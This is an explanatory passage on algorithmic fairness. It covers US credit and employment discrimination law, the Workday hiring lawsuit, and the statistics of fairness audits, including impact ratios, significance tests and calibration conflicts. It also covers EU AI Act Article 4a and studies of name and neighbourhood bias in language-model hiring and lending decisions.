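A government can also narrow fairness law by changing the definition of discrimination. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race, from disparate impact, which is the unequal effect of a neutral practice, intended or not. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised both since 1977. Under its "effects test", a lender's neutral practice could be illegal if it harmed a protected group disproportionately, unless it served a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice could not serve as well.

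The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed this test on 21 July 2026. Neutral criteria now violate the regulation only if they act as proxies that someone designed or applied with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging a group. Suppose a lender's model gives points for years at the same address, and approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. The old rule might have required the lender to show that the criterion served a real need and that no fairer alternative would work as well. Under the new rule, a gap of any size is not a violation by itself.

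The CFPB presents the change in its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* rule as a clarification of what the statute requires. According to KPMG (2026), the bureau argues that the words "on the basis of" do not refer to an action's effects. The change also follows an April 2025 executive order telling agencies to stop using disparate impact.

*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group NCLC, argues that the bureau has misread the law. Congress modelled the Act on *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 employment case in which the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact, and later amended the Act several times without rejecting the effects test. In 2015, the Supreme Court also allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. This history favours NCLC, but the Equal Credit Opportunity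 Act does not explicitly mention effects, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether such claims are allowed for credit in general.

A lower court may do so soon. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in May 2026 to overturn the rule, warning that the change makes harmful lending algorithms more likely. It also objects to the process, including a comment period of only 32 days. The rule applies while the case proceeds. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027 and that no hearing has been scheduled.

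Lenders still have reasons to compare outcomes across groups. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) warns that state laws and the Fair Housing Act may still impose liability for disparate impact. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong credit discrimination laws, and New York's financial regulator has written to remind lenders of that state's laws. A New York lender that uses one model for mortgages and car loans could therefore face claims over the model's effects on both, even though the federal credit rule now covers only intentional discrimination.

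The bureau left the rules on adverse-action notices unchanged. A lender must still tell a rejected applicant why it refused credit. She may learn, for example, that her short time at one address counted against her, but not who else that criterion excluded.

### "Unbiased AI" in federal purchasing

The federal government uses "bias" in another sense when it buys LLMs. An executive order of July 2025 told agencies to buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", and the White House budget office issued guidance on applying them that December. Under the first principle, truth-seeking, a model should answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty. Under the second, ideological neutrality, developers should not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

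The order's main example of the problem was an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Accuracy is easy to defend as an aim in such a case, but neutrality is harder to test because people disagree about which answers are partisan. The order lets vendors meet part of the second principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, so a transparency measure serves as evidence about model behaviour.

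Neither principle concerns selection rates, so an agency that bought a résumé screener built on a compliant model would still have to test those rates separately.

### Mobley v. Workday

In employment, Congress put rules for disparate-impact claims into statute in 1991, so a regulator cannot remove them by rewriting a regulation, though it can stop enforcing them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, supported the plaintiff early in *Mobley v. Workday*. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the agency relied on guidance about AI and adverse impact that has since been deleted. Private lawsuits now matter more, and one issue in *Mobley* is whether a vendor can be liable for its customers' hiring.

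Workday sells recruitment software to thousands of employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. He sued Workday in February 2023. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court found it plausible that employers had made Workday their "agent" by handing over part of the work of rejecting and advancing candidates, though it did not accept that Workday was an employment agency. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so the case is about disparate impact.

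To prove disparate impact on older applicants, the plaintiffs suing Workday must show a significant disparity, identify the practice at issue and show that the practice caused the disparity. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let them notify other applicants aged 40 and over, who could then join the age claim. Workday had argued that its software does not recommend anyone, but the court pointed to a feature that compares applicants' skills with a job posting and reports the match to employers as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The court also reasoned that all these applicants share the question of whether the system disadvantages older people, even if employers give its output different weight. The threshold at this stage was low, and the order did not decide whether the software discriminates.

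Lin has since ruled against Workday on several legal points. In March 2026, she held that the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, although two federal appeals courts have held otherwise. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) describes a June ruling that claims under California law could also proceed. Lin held that Workday could be directly liable under that law for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers were liable too.

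On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent much larger classes of applicants. They argue that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which could reproduce past bias (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday disputes this. The plaintiffs also say that some rejections arrived within hours, and that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, could have signalled his race.

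Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. Workday opposes the new classes and wants the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It calls itself a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions. Two companies built the three features at issue using different data, and each customer switches them on and configures them for itself. Workday says that for most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that any of these features scored them. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

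Workday has also said that its tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That is a good answer to a claim of intentional discrimination but a weaker one to a claim of disparate impact, because a tool can disadvantage older applicants through neutral details such as a long career history. Workday's point about the three features is stronger. If they work differently and each employer sets them up differently, a disparity at one employer may be weak evidence of a disparity at another, and the plaintiffs need a common practice to sue as a group.

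Both sides also rely on individual rejections, which are poor evidence of group differences. Workday notes that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same results from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. But by the plaintiffs' own figures, there were more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every thirteen applications. Most people would report rejections whether or not a tool disadvantaged them, so it is more useful to compare how often older and younger applicants advanced, with and without the features. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data obtained for the case do not include applicants' ages.

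## Measuring fairness from decision records

An outcome audit uses records of real decisions to calculate how often members of different groups received the favourable result. Even with complete records, an auditor must first decide what to count and whom to compare, and these choices can create or hide a gap between groups.

### Defining the decision and the groups

For the résumé screener, the decision could be the tool's score crossing the cut-off, the recruiter's invitation to an interview, or the job offer. Selection rates can differ between these stages because recruiters may overrule the tool and interviewers then choose among the people invited. The auditor also has to choose a time period and decide how to treat people who withdrew or applied twice.

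Selection rates need to be calculated separately for each job, because combined totals can show a gap that neither job has on its own. Suppose an employer is filling two jobs. For the engineering job, 500 men and 280 women apply, and 30% of each advance. For the marketing job, 500 men and 520 women apply, and 10% of each advance. In total, 200 of 1,000 men (20%) and 136 of 800 women (17%) advance. The difference arises only because a larger share of the women applied for the marketing job, which was harder to get. Pooling can also hide real gaps, as Bommasani and colleagues found in their hiring data.

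Similarly, comparing applicants by race or gender alone can hide disparities. Suppose that four groups of 100 applicants each are assessed, and 30 Black men, 30 white women, 10 Black women and 10 white men advance. Men and women both advance at 20%, and so do Black and white applicants. Only a comparison of all four groups reveals that Black women and white men advance a third as often as the others. But combining characteristics makes the groups smaller. If three of the five people in a group advance, their 60% becomes the highest rate, and every other group looks disadvantaged by comparison.

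An auditor should choose the decision, the groups and a minimum group size before seeing any results. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a worry among researchers about "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or model that produces the most flattering figures.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

The simplest way to get demographic data is to ask people for it. An employer, for example, can give applicants a voluntary form and keep the answers from recruiters. This is usually the most accurate source for the people who complete the form. But many leave it blank, and those who expect discrimination may have the strongest reason to do so.

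Auditors can also infer a person's group when it isn't recorded. Lenders often have no record of a borrower's race, so US analysts estimate it from surname and address. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, ignoring other groups. An applicant with this surname lives in a district where one in every 1,000 of the country's Black people and four in every 1,000 of its white people live. Multiplying 0.6 by 1 gives 0.6 for Black, and multiplying 0.4 by 4 gives 1.6 for white, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 0.6 divided by 2.2, or about 27%. The method assumes that surname and place of residence are unrelated among people of the same race.

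Inferring people's groups produces errors, and random errors make groups look more alike than they are. If an auditor guessed sex from first names and misclassified 20% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.85 between selection rates of 17% and 20% would appear to be about 0.91. Other errors can exaggerate the gap. The method works best on people whose names and addresses are typical of their group, and a biased screener may also recognise these people most easily, so an audit that correctly identifies only them could overstate the gap for the whole group. These estimates are more useful for studying large groups than for deciding how to treat one applicant.

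A third party that both sides trust, such as a university or a statistics office, can hold the demographic data instead. The employer sends each applicant's result under a code to the third party, which matches the codes to its own records and returns only group totals, so the employer isn't told any individual's race. But the matching can fail, and a total can identify someone if the group has only one member. The third party then has to withhold the figures for the smallest groups, so nobody outside learns how the system treats those groups.

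In the US, one routine source of demographic data may disappear. In July 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2026) proposed to end the EEO-1 and related reports, in which employers and some other organisations count their people by sex and race. These reports cover existing staff, so they can't supply selection rates for applicants. Still, an employer that no longer has to count its workforce has less reason to maintain the systems and categories that an audit would use. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the commission voted 2–1 to publish the proposal, and one commissioner defended collecting demographic data for work on disparate impact. Seyfarth adds that the reporting duties remain until a final rule removes them.

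### Rates, ratios and the four-fifths rule

From here on, assume that the 1,000 men and 800 women all applied for one job. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, which is the higher of the two:

(136 ÷ 800) ÷ (200 ÷ 1,000) = 0.17 ÷ 0.20 = 0.85

Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination, and the EEOC itself calls it "merely a rule of thumb" (quoted in Gerchick and colleagues). It gives auditors a common starting point but has two practical weaknesses.

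One problem with the impact ratio is that it depends on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. Suppose 98% of men and 90% of women pass an early check for basic qualifications. The impact ratio is 0.92, well above the threshold. Yet 10% of women fail, compared with 2% of men, so women are five times as likely to be screened out. Reporting both pass and failure rates, along with the number of people involved, avoids this problem.

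The rule also doesn't account for sample size. When five of ten men and three of ten women advance, the ratio is 0.6. If one more of those women advanced, it would be 0.8.

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which also set out how employers can justify a test that has an adverse impact. The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the agency projected in its agenda a final action in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027, and that other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan had gone to the White House for review. Rescission would remove much of the threshold's official standing in employment. Employers could still calculate the ratio, and would still need a way to decide when to investigate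 a gap.

### Testing whether chance could explain the gap

A significance test asks how often a gap at least this large would appear if the process gave both groups the same chance of advancing. For two selection rates, auditors commonly use the two-proportion z-test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate. The numerator is the gap, and the denominator is the standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance.

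In the example, 336 of 1,800 applicants advance, so p is about 0.187. The standard error is about 0.0185 and the gap is 0.03, which gives a z of about 1.6. A gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in ten. By convention, analysts call a result significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by chance one time in twenty, so this gap is not significant.

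If the employer had ten times as many applicants, with 2,000 of 10,000 men and 1,360 of 8,000 women advancing, the selection rates and the impact ratio would be unchanged, but z would rise to about 5.1. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than once in a million times.

| | 1,800 applicants | 18,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| z | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| 95% range for the ratio | 0.70 to 1.04 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
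| Women short of the men's rate | 24 | 240 |

The third row is a confidence interval, the range of underlying ratios that fit the data reasonably well. For the smaller employer, it includes both equal treatment and a ratio well below four-fifths. This employer has too few applicants for the insignificant z to be evidence that the tool is fair. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 20% and 17%, it would need roughly 2,600 applicants of each sex.

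The larger employer passes the four-fifths rule but fails the significance test. This can happen because the ratio measures the size of the gap, while z measures how hard the gap is to attribute to chance. With enough applicants, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant, so an auditor needs both measures. A manager may find the last row more useful than either. If women had advanced at the men's rate, 240 more would have reached an interview.

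The z-test assumes that decisions are independent, which fails if the same person applies thirty times and gets thirty rejections from one tool. With very small groups, an exact test that counts the possible outcomes is more reliable. An employer that tests twenty jobs at the usual threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if it treats men and women alike in every job. It could demand stronger evidence for each job, but it would then miss more real gaps. Alternatively, it could treat a single significant result as a reason to collect more data.

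An auditor can't tell from a significant gap alone why it exists. The women might have less of some relevant experience, or the tool might mark down career breaks. Comparing men and women with the same qualifications can help explain the gap, but it can also hide the problem. If the tool rewards unbroken employment and the job doesn't require it, comparing only people with unbroken employment removes the effect the auditor is looking for. The auditor therefore needs to justify each qualification before adjusting for it.

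### When some applicants' group is unknown

The calculations so far assume that the employer knows every applicant's sex. Suppose another 400 applicants left the question blank, and 60 of them advanced. An auditor who drops them gets the same ratio as before, 0.85. But the true ratio could be very different, depending on the sex of those applicants.

| Assumption about the 400 | Men advancing | Women advancing | Impact ratio |
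|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 200 of 1,000 | 136 of 800 | Women 0.85 |
| The 60 who advanced are men, the rest women | 260 of 1,060 | 136 of 1,140 | Women 0.49 |
| The 60 who advanced are women, the rest men | 200 of 1,340 | 196 of 860 | Men 0.65 |

The same records are consistent with a severe disadvantage for either women or men. No significance test can resolve this ambiguity, because the z statistic measures only chance. If the known and unknown groups both grew tenfold, z would become larger and more misleading.

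These extremes are unlikely, because they require success among the 400 to depend entirely on sex. A milder assumption is that the 400 include the same proportions of men and women as the other applicants, or about 222 men and 178 women. If all 60 successful applicants are men, the women's ratio is then about 0.65. If all 60 are women, the men's ratio is about 0.82. This range is narrower but still includes a clear breach of the four-fifths rule.

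Gerchick and colleagues use a different method for New York's published hiring audits, in which missing data are common. They assign every unknown applicant to one group, calculate that group's lowest and highest possible selection rates, and leave the other groups alone:

selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

For the women in the example, the selection rate could be anywhere from 11% (136 ÷ 1,200) to 45% (536 ÷ 1,200). Dividing these rates by the men's 20% gives ratios from 0.57 to 2.23. The upper end is too high because it assumes that all 400 unknown applicants advanced, when only 60 did. The researchers acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group, and offer the bounds as a demonstration. An auditor who knows how many of the unknown applicants advanced should use that number.

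The best remedy is to ask the 400 again. If that fails, the audit should report the range alongside the headline ratio. Leaving out the missing applicants also assumes that the men and women among them advanced at about the same rates as the men and women who answered.

### COMPAS and the choice of criterion

Selection rates do not show whether each decision was right. Other fairness measures compare decisions with what happened afterwards, and the two sides in the dispute over the COMPAS reoffending scores relied on different measures of this kind.

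ProPublica objected to unequal error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the tool had labelled high-risk. The false-negative rate is the share of people who did reoffend but whom the tool had labelled low-risk. The criterion of equal error rates requires both to be the same in every group:

- False-positive rate = false positives ÷ everyone who did not reoffend
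- False-negative rate = false negatives ÷ everyone who did reoffend

The developer replied that COMPAS was calibrated. A tool is calibrated across groups if people with the same score reoffend equally often whatever their group. In symbols, P(reoffends | score = s, group = a) is the same for every group a. A judge can then interpret a score the same way for every defendant.

Both criteria sound fair, but they conflict when groups have different base rates (the share of people who go on to reoffend). In each of two invented groups of 1,000 people, 60% of those labelled high-risk reoffend and 20% of those labelled low-risk do, so the tool is calibrated. Overall, half the people in group A reoffend, compared with 30% in group B.

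| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Labelled high-risk | 750 | 250 |
| High-risk, did not reoffend | 300 | 100 |
| Low-risk, did reoffend | 50 | 150 |
| False-positive rate | 300 ÷ 500 = 60% | 100 ÷ 700 = 14% |
| False-negative rate | 50 ÷ 500 = 10% | 150 ÷ 300 = 50% |

Someone who will never reoffend is four times as likely to be labelled high-risk in group A as in group B. The tool does not treat the groups differently, but group A has a higher base rate of reoffending. A calibrated tool therefore has to label a larger share of group A high-risk, and some of those labels are wrong.

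A little algebra shows that better numbers would not remove the conflict. Write b for a group's base rate, v for the share of high-risk labels that prove correct, FPR for the false-positive rate and FNR for the false-negative rate. In a group of N people, the correct high-risk labels number (1 − FNR) × b × N. For each correct label there are (1 − v) ÷ v wrong ones. Dividing the wrong labels by the (1 − b) × N people who do not reoffend gives:

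FPR = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − FNR)

If v and FNR are the same in both groups but b differs, the false-positive rates must differ. The exception is a tool with no false positives, but keeping its low-risk label calibrated as well would require it to have no false negatives either. Calibration and equal error rates can therefore hold together only if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no mistakes, which is why people call this an impossibility result. A developer could equalise the error rates by giving each group its own cut-off, but the same score could then lead to different treatment depending on the defendant's race.

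Vadlamani and colleagues describe AVOIR, a fairness-checking tool that confirmed both ProPublica's claim and the developer's. An auditor who reports that a system "passed" gives readers very little information without naming the fairness criterion it met.

The choice of criterion should depend on how the decision affects people. If a high-risk label keeps somebody in jail, there is a strong argument for comparing false-positive rates first, because they measure how often the system imposes that harm without cause. If a judge uses the score as one piece of evidence among many, calibration matters more, because a score that means different things for different groups would mislead the judge. In either case, the auditor should publish the results for both criteria so that readers can see the trade-off.

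Both criteria are hard to apply in hiring because an employer never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, so it can't count the good candidates it turned away. Lenders likewise never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. An employer could interview a random sample of people below the cut-off to find out, though few will want to pay for it. Impact ratios don't require this information, which helps explain their popularity, but they can't distinguish a faulty tool from a real difference in qualifications. The COMPAS data have a related weakness because they rely on official records of arrests and convictions, which can miss offences that police never discover.

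### What Article 4a permits

EU data protection law can prevent an auditor from making some of these calculations, because it generally prohibits the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Comparing ethnic groups, or people with and without a disability, therefore requires an exception. Sex and age are not special categories, so the comparison of men and women in the example would need only an ordinary legal basis.

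Article 4a, which the European Union added to the AI Act in July 2026, provides one. It replaces a narrower provision that covered only providers of high-risk systems. Processing has to be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
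- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and documentation.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

For organisations other than providers of high-risk systems, the article's permission covers only biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. This permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

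| Organisation | May process sensitive data to look for bias | Duty to look for bias under Articles 4a and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Yes | Yes, under Article 10, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Yes | None |
| Provider or deployer of another system or model | Yes | None |

The European Parliament and Council explain that they extended the permission because deployers' actions and systems outside the high-risk list can also cause harmful bias. They wanted the permission to apply early so that providers could prepare before their own duty begins. That duty concerns the data used to build and test a system. The employer holds the records of who got an interview and may examine them for ethnic disparities, but these articles don't require it to. Article 27 separately requires some deployers, though not every private employer, to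 assess a system's effect on fundamental rights.

The conditions suit some audits better than others. A vendor testing whether its model reacts to names could often use invented résumés, and would then struggle to show that it needed real applicants' ethnicity. An outcome audit has a stronger claim, because nobody can calculate real applicants' selection rates from invented résumés. The ban on sharing creates more difficulty, because it seems to prevent an employer from relying on Article 4a to give ethnicity data to an outside auditor, and the article does not mention trusted third parties. It might be safer for the third party to collect the data itself, but it would then need its own legal basis.

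### Privacy objections and replies

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a position paper by the digital rights network and eight other organisations, calls the permission "a worrying derogation". It argues that Article 4a will make processing sensitive data a normal part of building and running AI, when it should be exceptional. It also doubts the safeguards, because recent research suggests that advanced AI tools can re-identify people in pseudonymised data. It adds that misuse will be harder for authorities to find in systems outside the high-risk category, because these are exempt from most of the AI Act's requirements.

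The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor took a more favourable view of the proposal in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (January 2026). They accepted that processing sensitive data creates risks for the people concerned, but reasoned that undetected bias could create a wider risk for everyone the system is later used to assess, and that no list of high-risk systems could be complete. They supported the extension in principle, provided that the bias was serious enough to justify it.

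The EDPB and EDPS also asked for changes, and got several. The European Commission's draft would have required processing to be only "necessary", and the legislators restored "strictly necessary" in the final text. The two authorities had warned that the word "may" left it unclear whether all providers and deployers would have a duty to look for bias, and the legislators stated that they would not. They also wanted examples of systems outside the high-risk list that would justify the processing, and the final explanatory text mentions tools that assess applications for public permits and licences.

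EDRi's objection to pseudonymisation is strong. A dataset that combines ethnicity, health and a full career history can identify a person without a name, and a leak would harm people who gave the information to prevent discrimination. Strict deletion reduces this danger but makes repeated audits harder. An employer that finds and corrects an ethnic gap in March has to delete the underlying data, and may have to ask for it again if the vendor replaces the model in June. If the employer kept the group totals, it could compare the old and new selection rates, but it could not rerun the same applicants through the new model.

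The joint opinion says that data protection authorities would supervise this processing, which partly answers the concern about oversight. Their powers do not depend on whether the AI Act classes a system as high-risk. An organisation must also be able to produce its written reasons for using the data, which helps an authority that already suspects a problem. However, Article 4a does not require the organisation to publish those reasons or to notify anyone before it starts using the data.

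## Testing fairness by experiment and across a whole process

Outcome records can show a gap between men and women but not its cause, because no applicant went through the tool twice, once as a man and once as a woman.

Records also omit people who never reached the tool. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research in which words such as "competitive" and "dominant" in job adverts weakened women's sense of belonging. Selection rates leave out women who don't apply for this reason. Rejected applicants appear in the records, but nobody learns how they would have done in the job, which *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) calls the "selective labels" problem.

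An experiment can isolate how a person's apparent group affects an AI tool's output, but an auditor has to follow the whole process to find out who dropped out before or after the tool was used.

### How to run a paired test

The two applications in a paired test differ only in a signal of group membership, so qualifications can't explain a different result. The method comes from field experiments in which researchers sent invented applications to real employers.

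An auditor would test the résumé screener with a set of résumés and job descriptions, copying each résumé under different names. Borderline candidates are the most useful, because a small bias rarely changes the decision on a very strong or very weak candidate. Using many names prevents one unusual name from skewing the result. The auditor should submit each copy separately, using the vendor's actual prompt and settings.

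*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* applied this design to 6,006 real entry-level job postings, with four pairs of invented candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The model received one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

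Only pairs with different answers affect the gap. If b is the number of pairs in which only the white-named candidate advanced, c the number in which only the Black-named candidate did, and N the total number of pairs, then:

gap = (b − c) ÷ N

For GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2023 model, b was 953 and c was 443, which gives the gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. In the other 94% of pairs, both candidates got the same answer. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the difference between b and c:

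χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

By convention, a value above 3.84 is significant. The test assumes that pairs are independent, but each posting had four pairs. The researchers therefore drew 6,006 postings at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

The auditor also needs to repeat identical requests, because a score can change even when the name doesn't. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that three models accessed through a provider returned the same score for identical requests only 35% to 56% of the time. This noise can look like bias. Suppose an auditor compares the gap between the highest and lowest scores among six groups with the gap between two identical runs. Even if the model treats every group alike, the first gap will be about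 2.25 times the second on average, because six random draws spread further than two. Morla and colleagues made this comparison in an early draft and mistook a ratio of about 2.4 for a substantial disparity. The auditor should instead compare the spread across six groups with the spread across six identical runs.

If the test finds no bias, the auditor has to show that the test could have detected one. One way is to add a known bias to the results and see whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, shifted one group by half a position in rankings of four candidates, and their analysis recovered a shift of 0.48. When they shifted the group by only a tenth of a position, the analysis could not distinguish the bias from chance.

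### What the test may be measuring instead

Names convey more than race. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers what thirty names suggested to them. The volunteers identified the intended race every time, but they also judged the Black-coded names to be lower-status in 56% of ratings and the white-coded names in none. In 95% of ratings, they assumed that people with the Hispanic-coded names were born abroad. A gap in how a system treats "Lakisha Washington" and "Emily Walsh" could therefore reflect assumptions about class as well as race. The gap would still harm a real Lakisha Washington, but the auditor couldn't say with confidence what caused it.

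The result of a fairness test can depend on how the test signals a person's group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice, and signalled the user's race through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label. GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared to favour Black users with some signals and to disfavour them with others. Hiring tests that rely on names alone have the same weakness, although the study did not cover hiring decisions.

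Tests that use simple prompts can miss gaps in how a model treats different groups. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models about 110 real information-technology résumés under different names, with instructions not to discriminate. With a bare prompt, the gaps in interview rates were small. When the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gaps rose to as much as 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. For Mistral Small, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points.

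The models' explanations did not reveal the problem. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, but race and sex never appeared in its written reasoning. Removing names may not be enough, because several models favoured candidates who listed an affiliation with Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black institutions, over those who listed mostly white ones.

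Models can also recognise an obvious test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four different names, the models ranked all four equally every time and usually identified the request as a fairness test.

### Why studies disagree about the direction of bias

Llama-3.1-8B, a small openly available model from Meta, looks biased in opposite directions in two studies. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, it advanced Black-named candidates 3.01 points more often than white-named ones, the largest such gap among the fourteen models. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested mortgage decisions and found it the harshest of four models towards minority neighbourhoods.

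Agarwal and colleagues took 8,373 real applications that lenders had refused in five US states. They gave each one to language models twice, once with the original neighbourhood, which had a large minority population, and once with a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances stayed the same. In New York, Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods, but 34.0% of the same applications when the neighbourhood was changed to a mostly white one. Two other models also refused the minority-neighbourhood versions more often.

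The fourth model, Mistral-7B, made nearly the same decisions for both versions, but tended to give more reasons for refusal when the neighbourhood had a large minority population. A test of decisions alone would have missed this. Applicants use those reasons to decide what to fix before reapplying, so a longer list can discourage them or lead them to fix the wrong problem. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood's make-up did not consistently help.

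These were small models, and the prompt stated the percentage of minority residents, which a lender could leave out. The two neighbourhoods could also differ slightly in income, so race may not explain the whole gap. The two Llama results are compatible because one concerns a person's name in a job application and the other a neighbourhood statistic in a loan application, and a model may respond differently to each.

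The direction of bias can also depend on what the auditor asks the model to produce. Most of the newer models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* favoured women for interviews, by up to 5.80 points. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) instead asked five models to estimate salaries. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by between 0.98% and 2.82%, whether it played an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert.

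Part of that salary gap came from wording. The male versions contained adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions adjectives such as "empathetic", to imitate how people often describe candidates. Keita and colleagues used 300 résumés to separate the effect of these adjectives from that of the name, title and pronouns. Where they could detect the second effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. To measure the effect of a name alone, an auditor should keep all other wording the same.

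*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire women than men and rated women as more qualified, but recommended paying them less. Because both patterns appeared in the same study, differences between models can't fully explain why women do better on interviews and worse on pay. An employer whose tool both shortlists candidates and suggests salaries needs to test the two outputs separately.

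Some studies find almost no bias. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. Their study followed up *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of charitable-aid decisions in which models favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time but penalised some when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, Black-named candidates scored only 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by about a tenth of a position, an effect at least as large as any group difference.

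This is good evidence against large name effects in those models under those conditions. But the researchers used short, bare prompts, and Karvonen and Marks found that bare prompts can hide gaps. An employer who gives the same model a long company description could get a different result.

### Following candidates through an employment agency

Even a perfect paired test covers only one step in hiring. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) followed candidates through a whole process at Barcelona Activa, a city agency that finds candidates for employers. The data contained about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each linking a candidate to a vacancy. The agency's analysts search for candidates with TalentClue, a commercial platform whose matching method is secret even from the agency.

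| Stage | What the agency could see |
|---|---|
| 1. An employer submits a vacancy | The requirements, but it had no procedure for checking them for bias |
| 2. The agency assigns an analyst | Who handles the vacancy, but it had no way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. The analyst chooses search terms | No record of the terms |
| 4. TalentClue searches and ranks | Neither the matching method nor the filters analysts used |
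| 5. TalentClue returns profiles | The profiles returned, but not those left out |
| 6. The analyst makes a shortlist | The shortlist, but no reasons |
| 7. The employer interviews and hires | No systematic record of outcomes |

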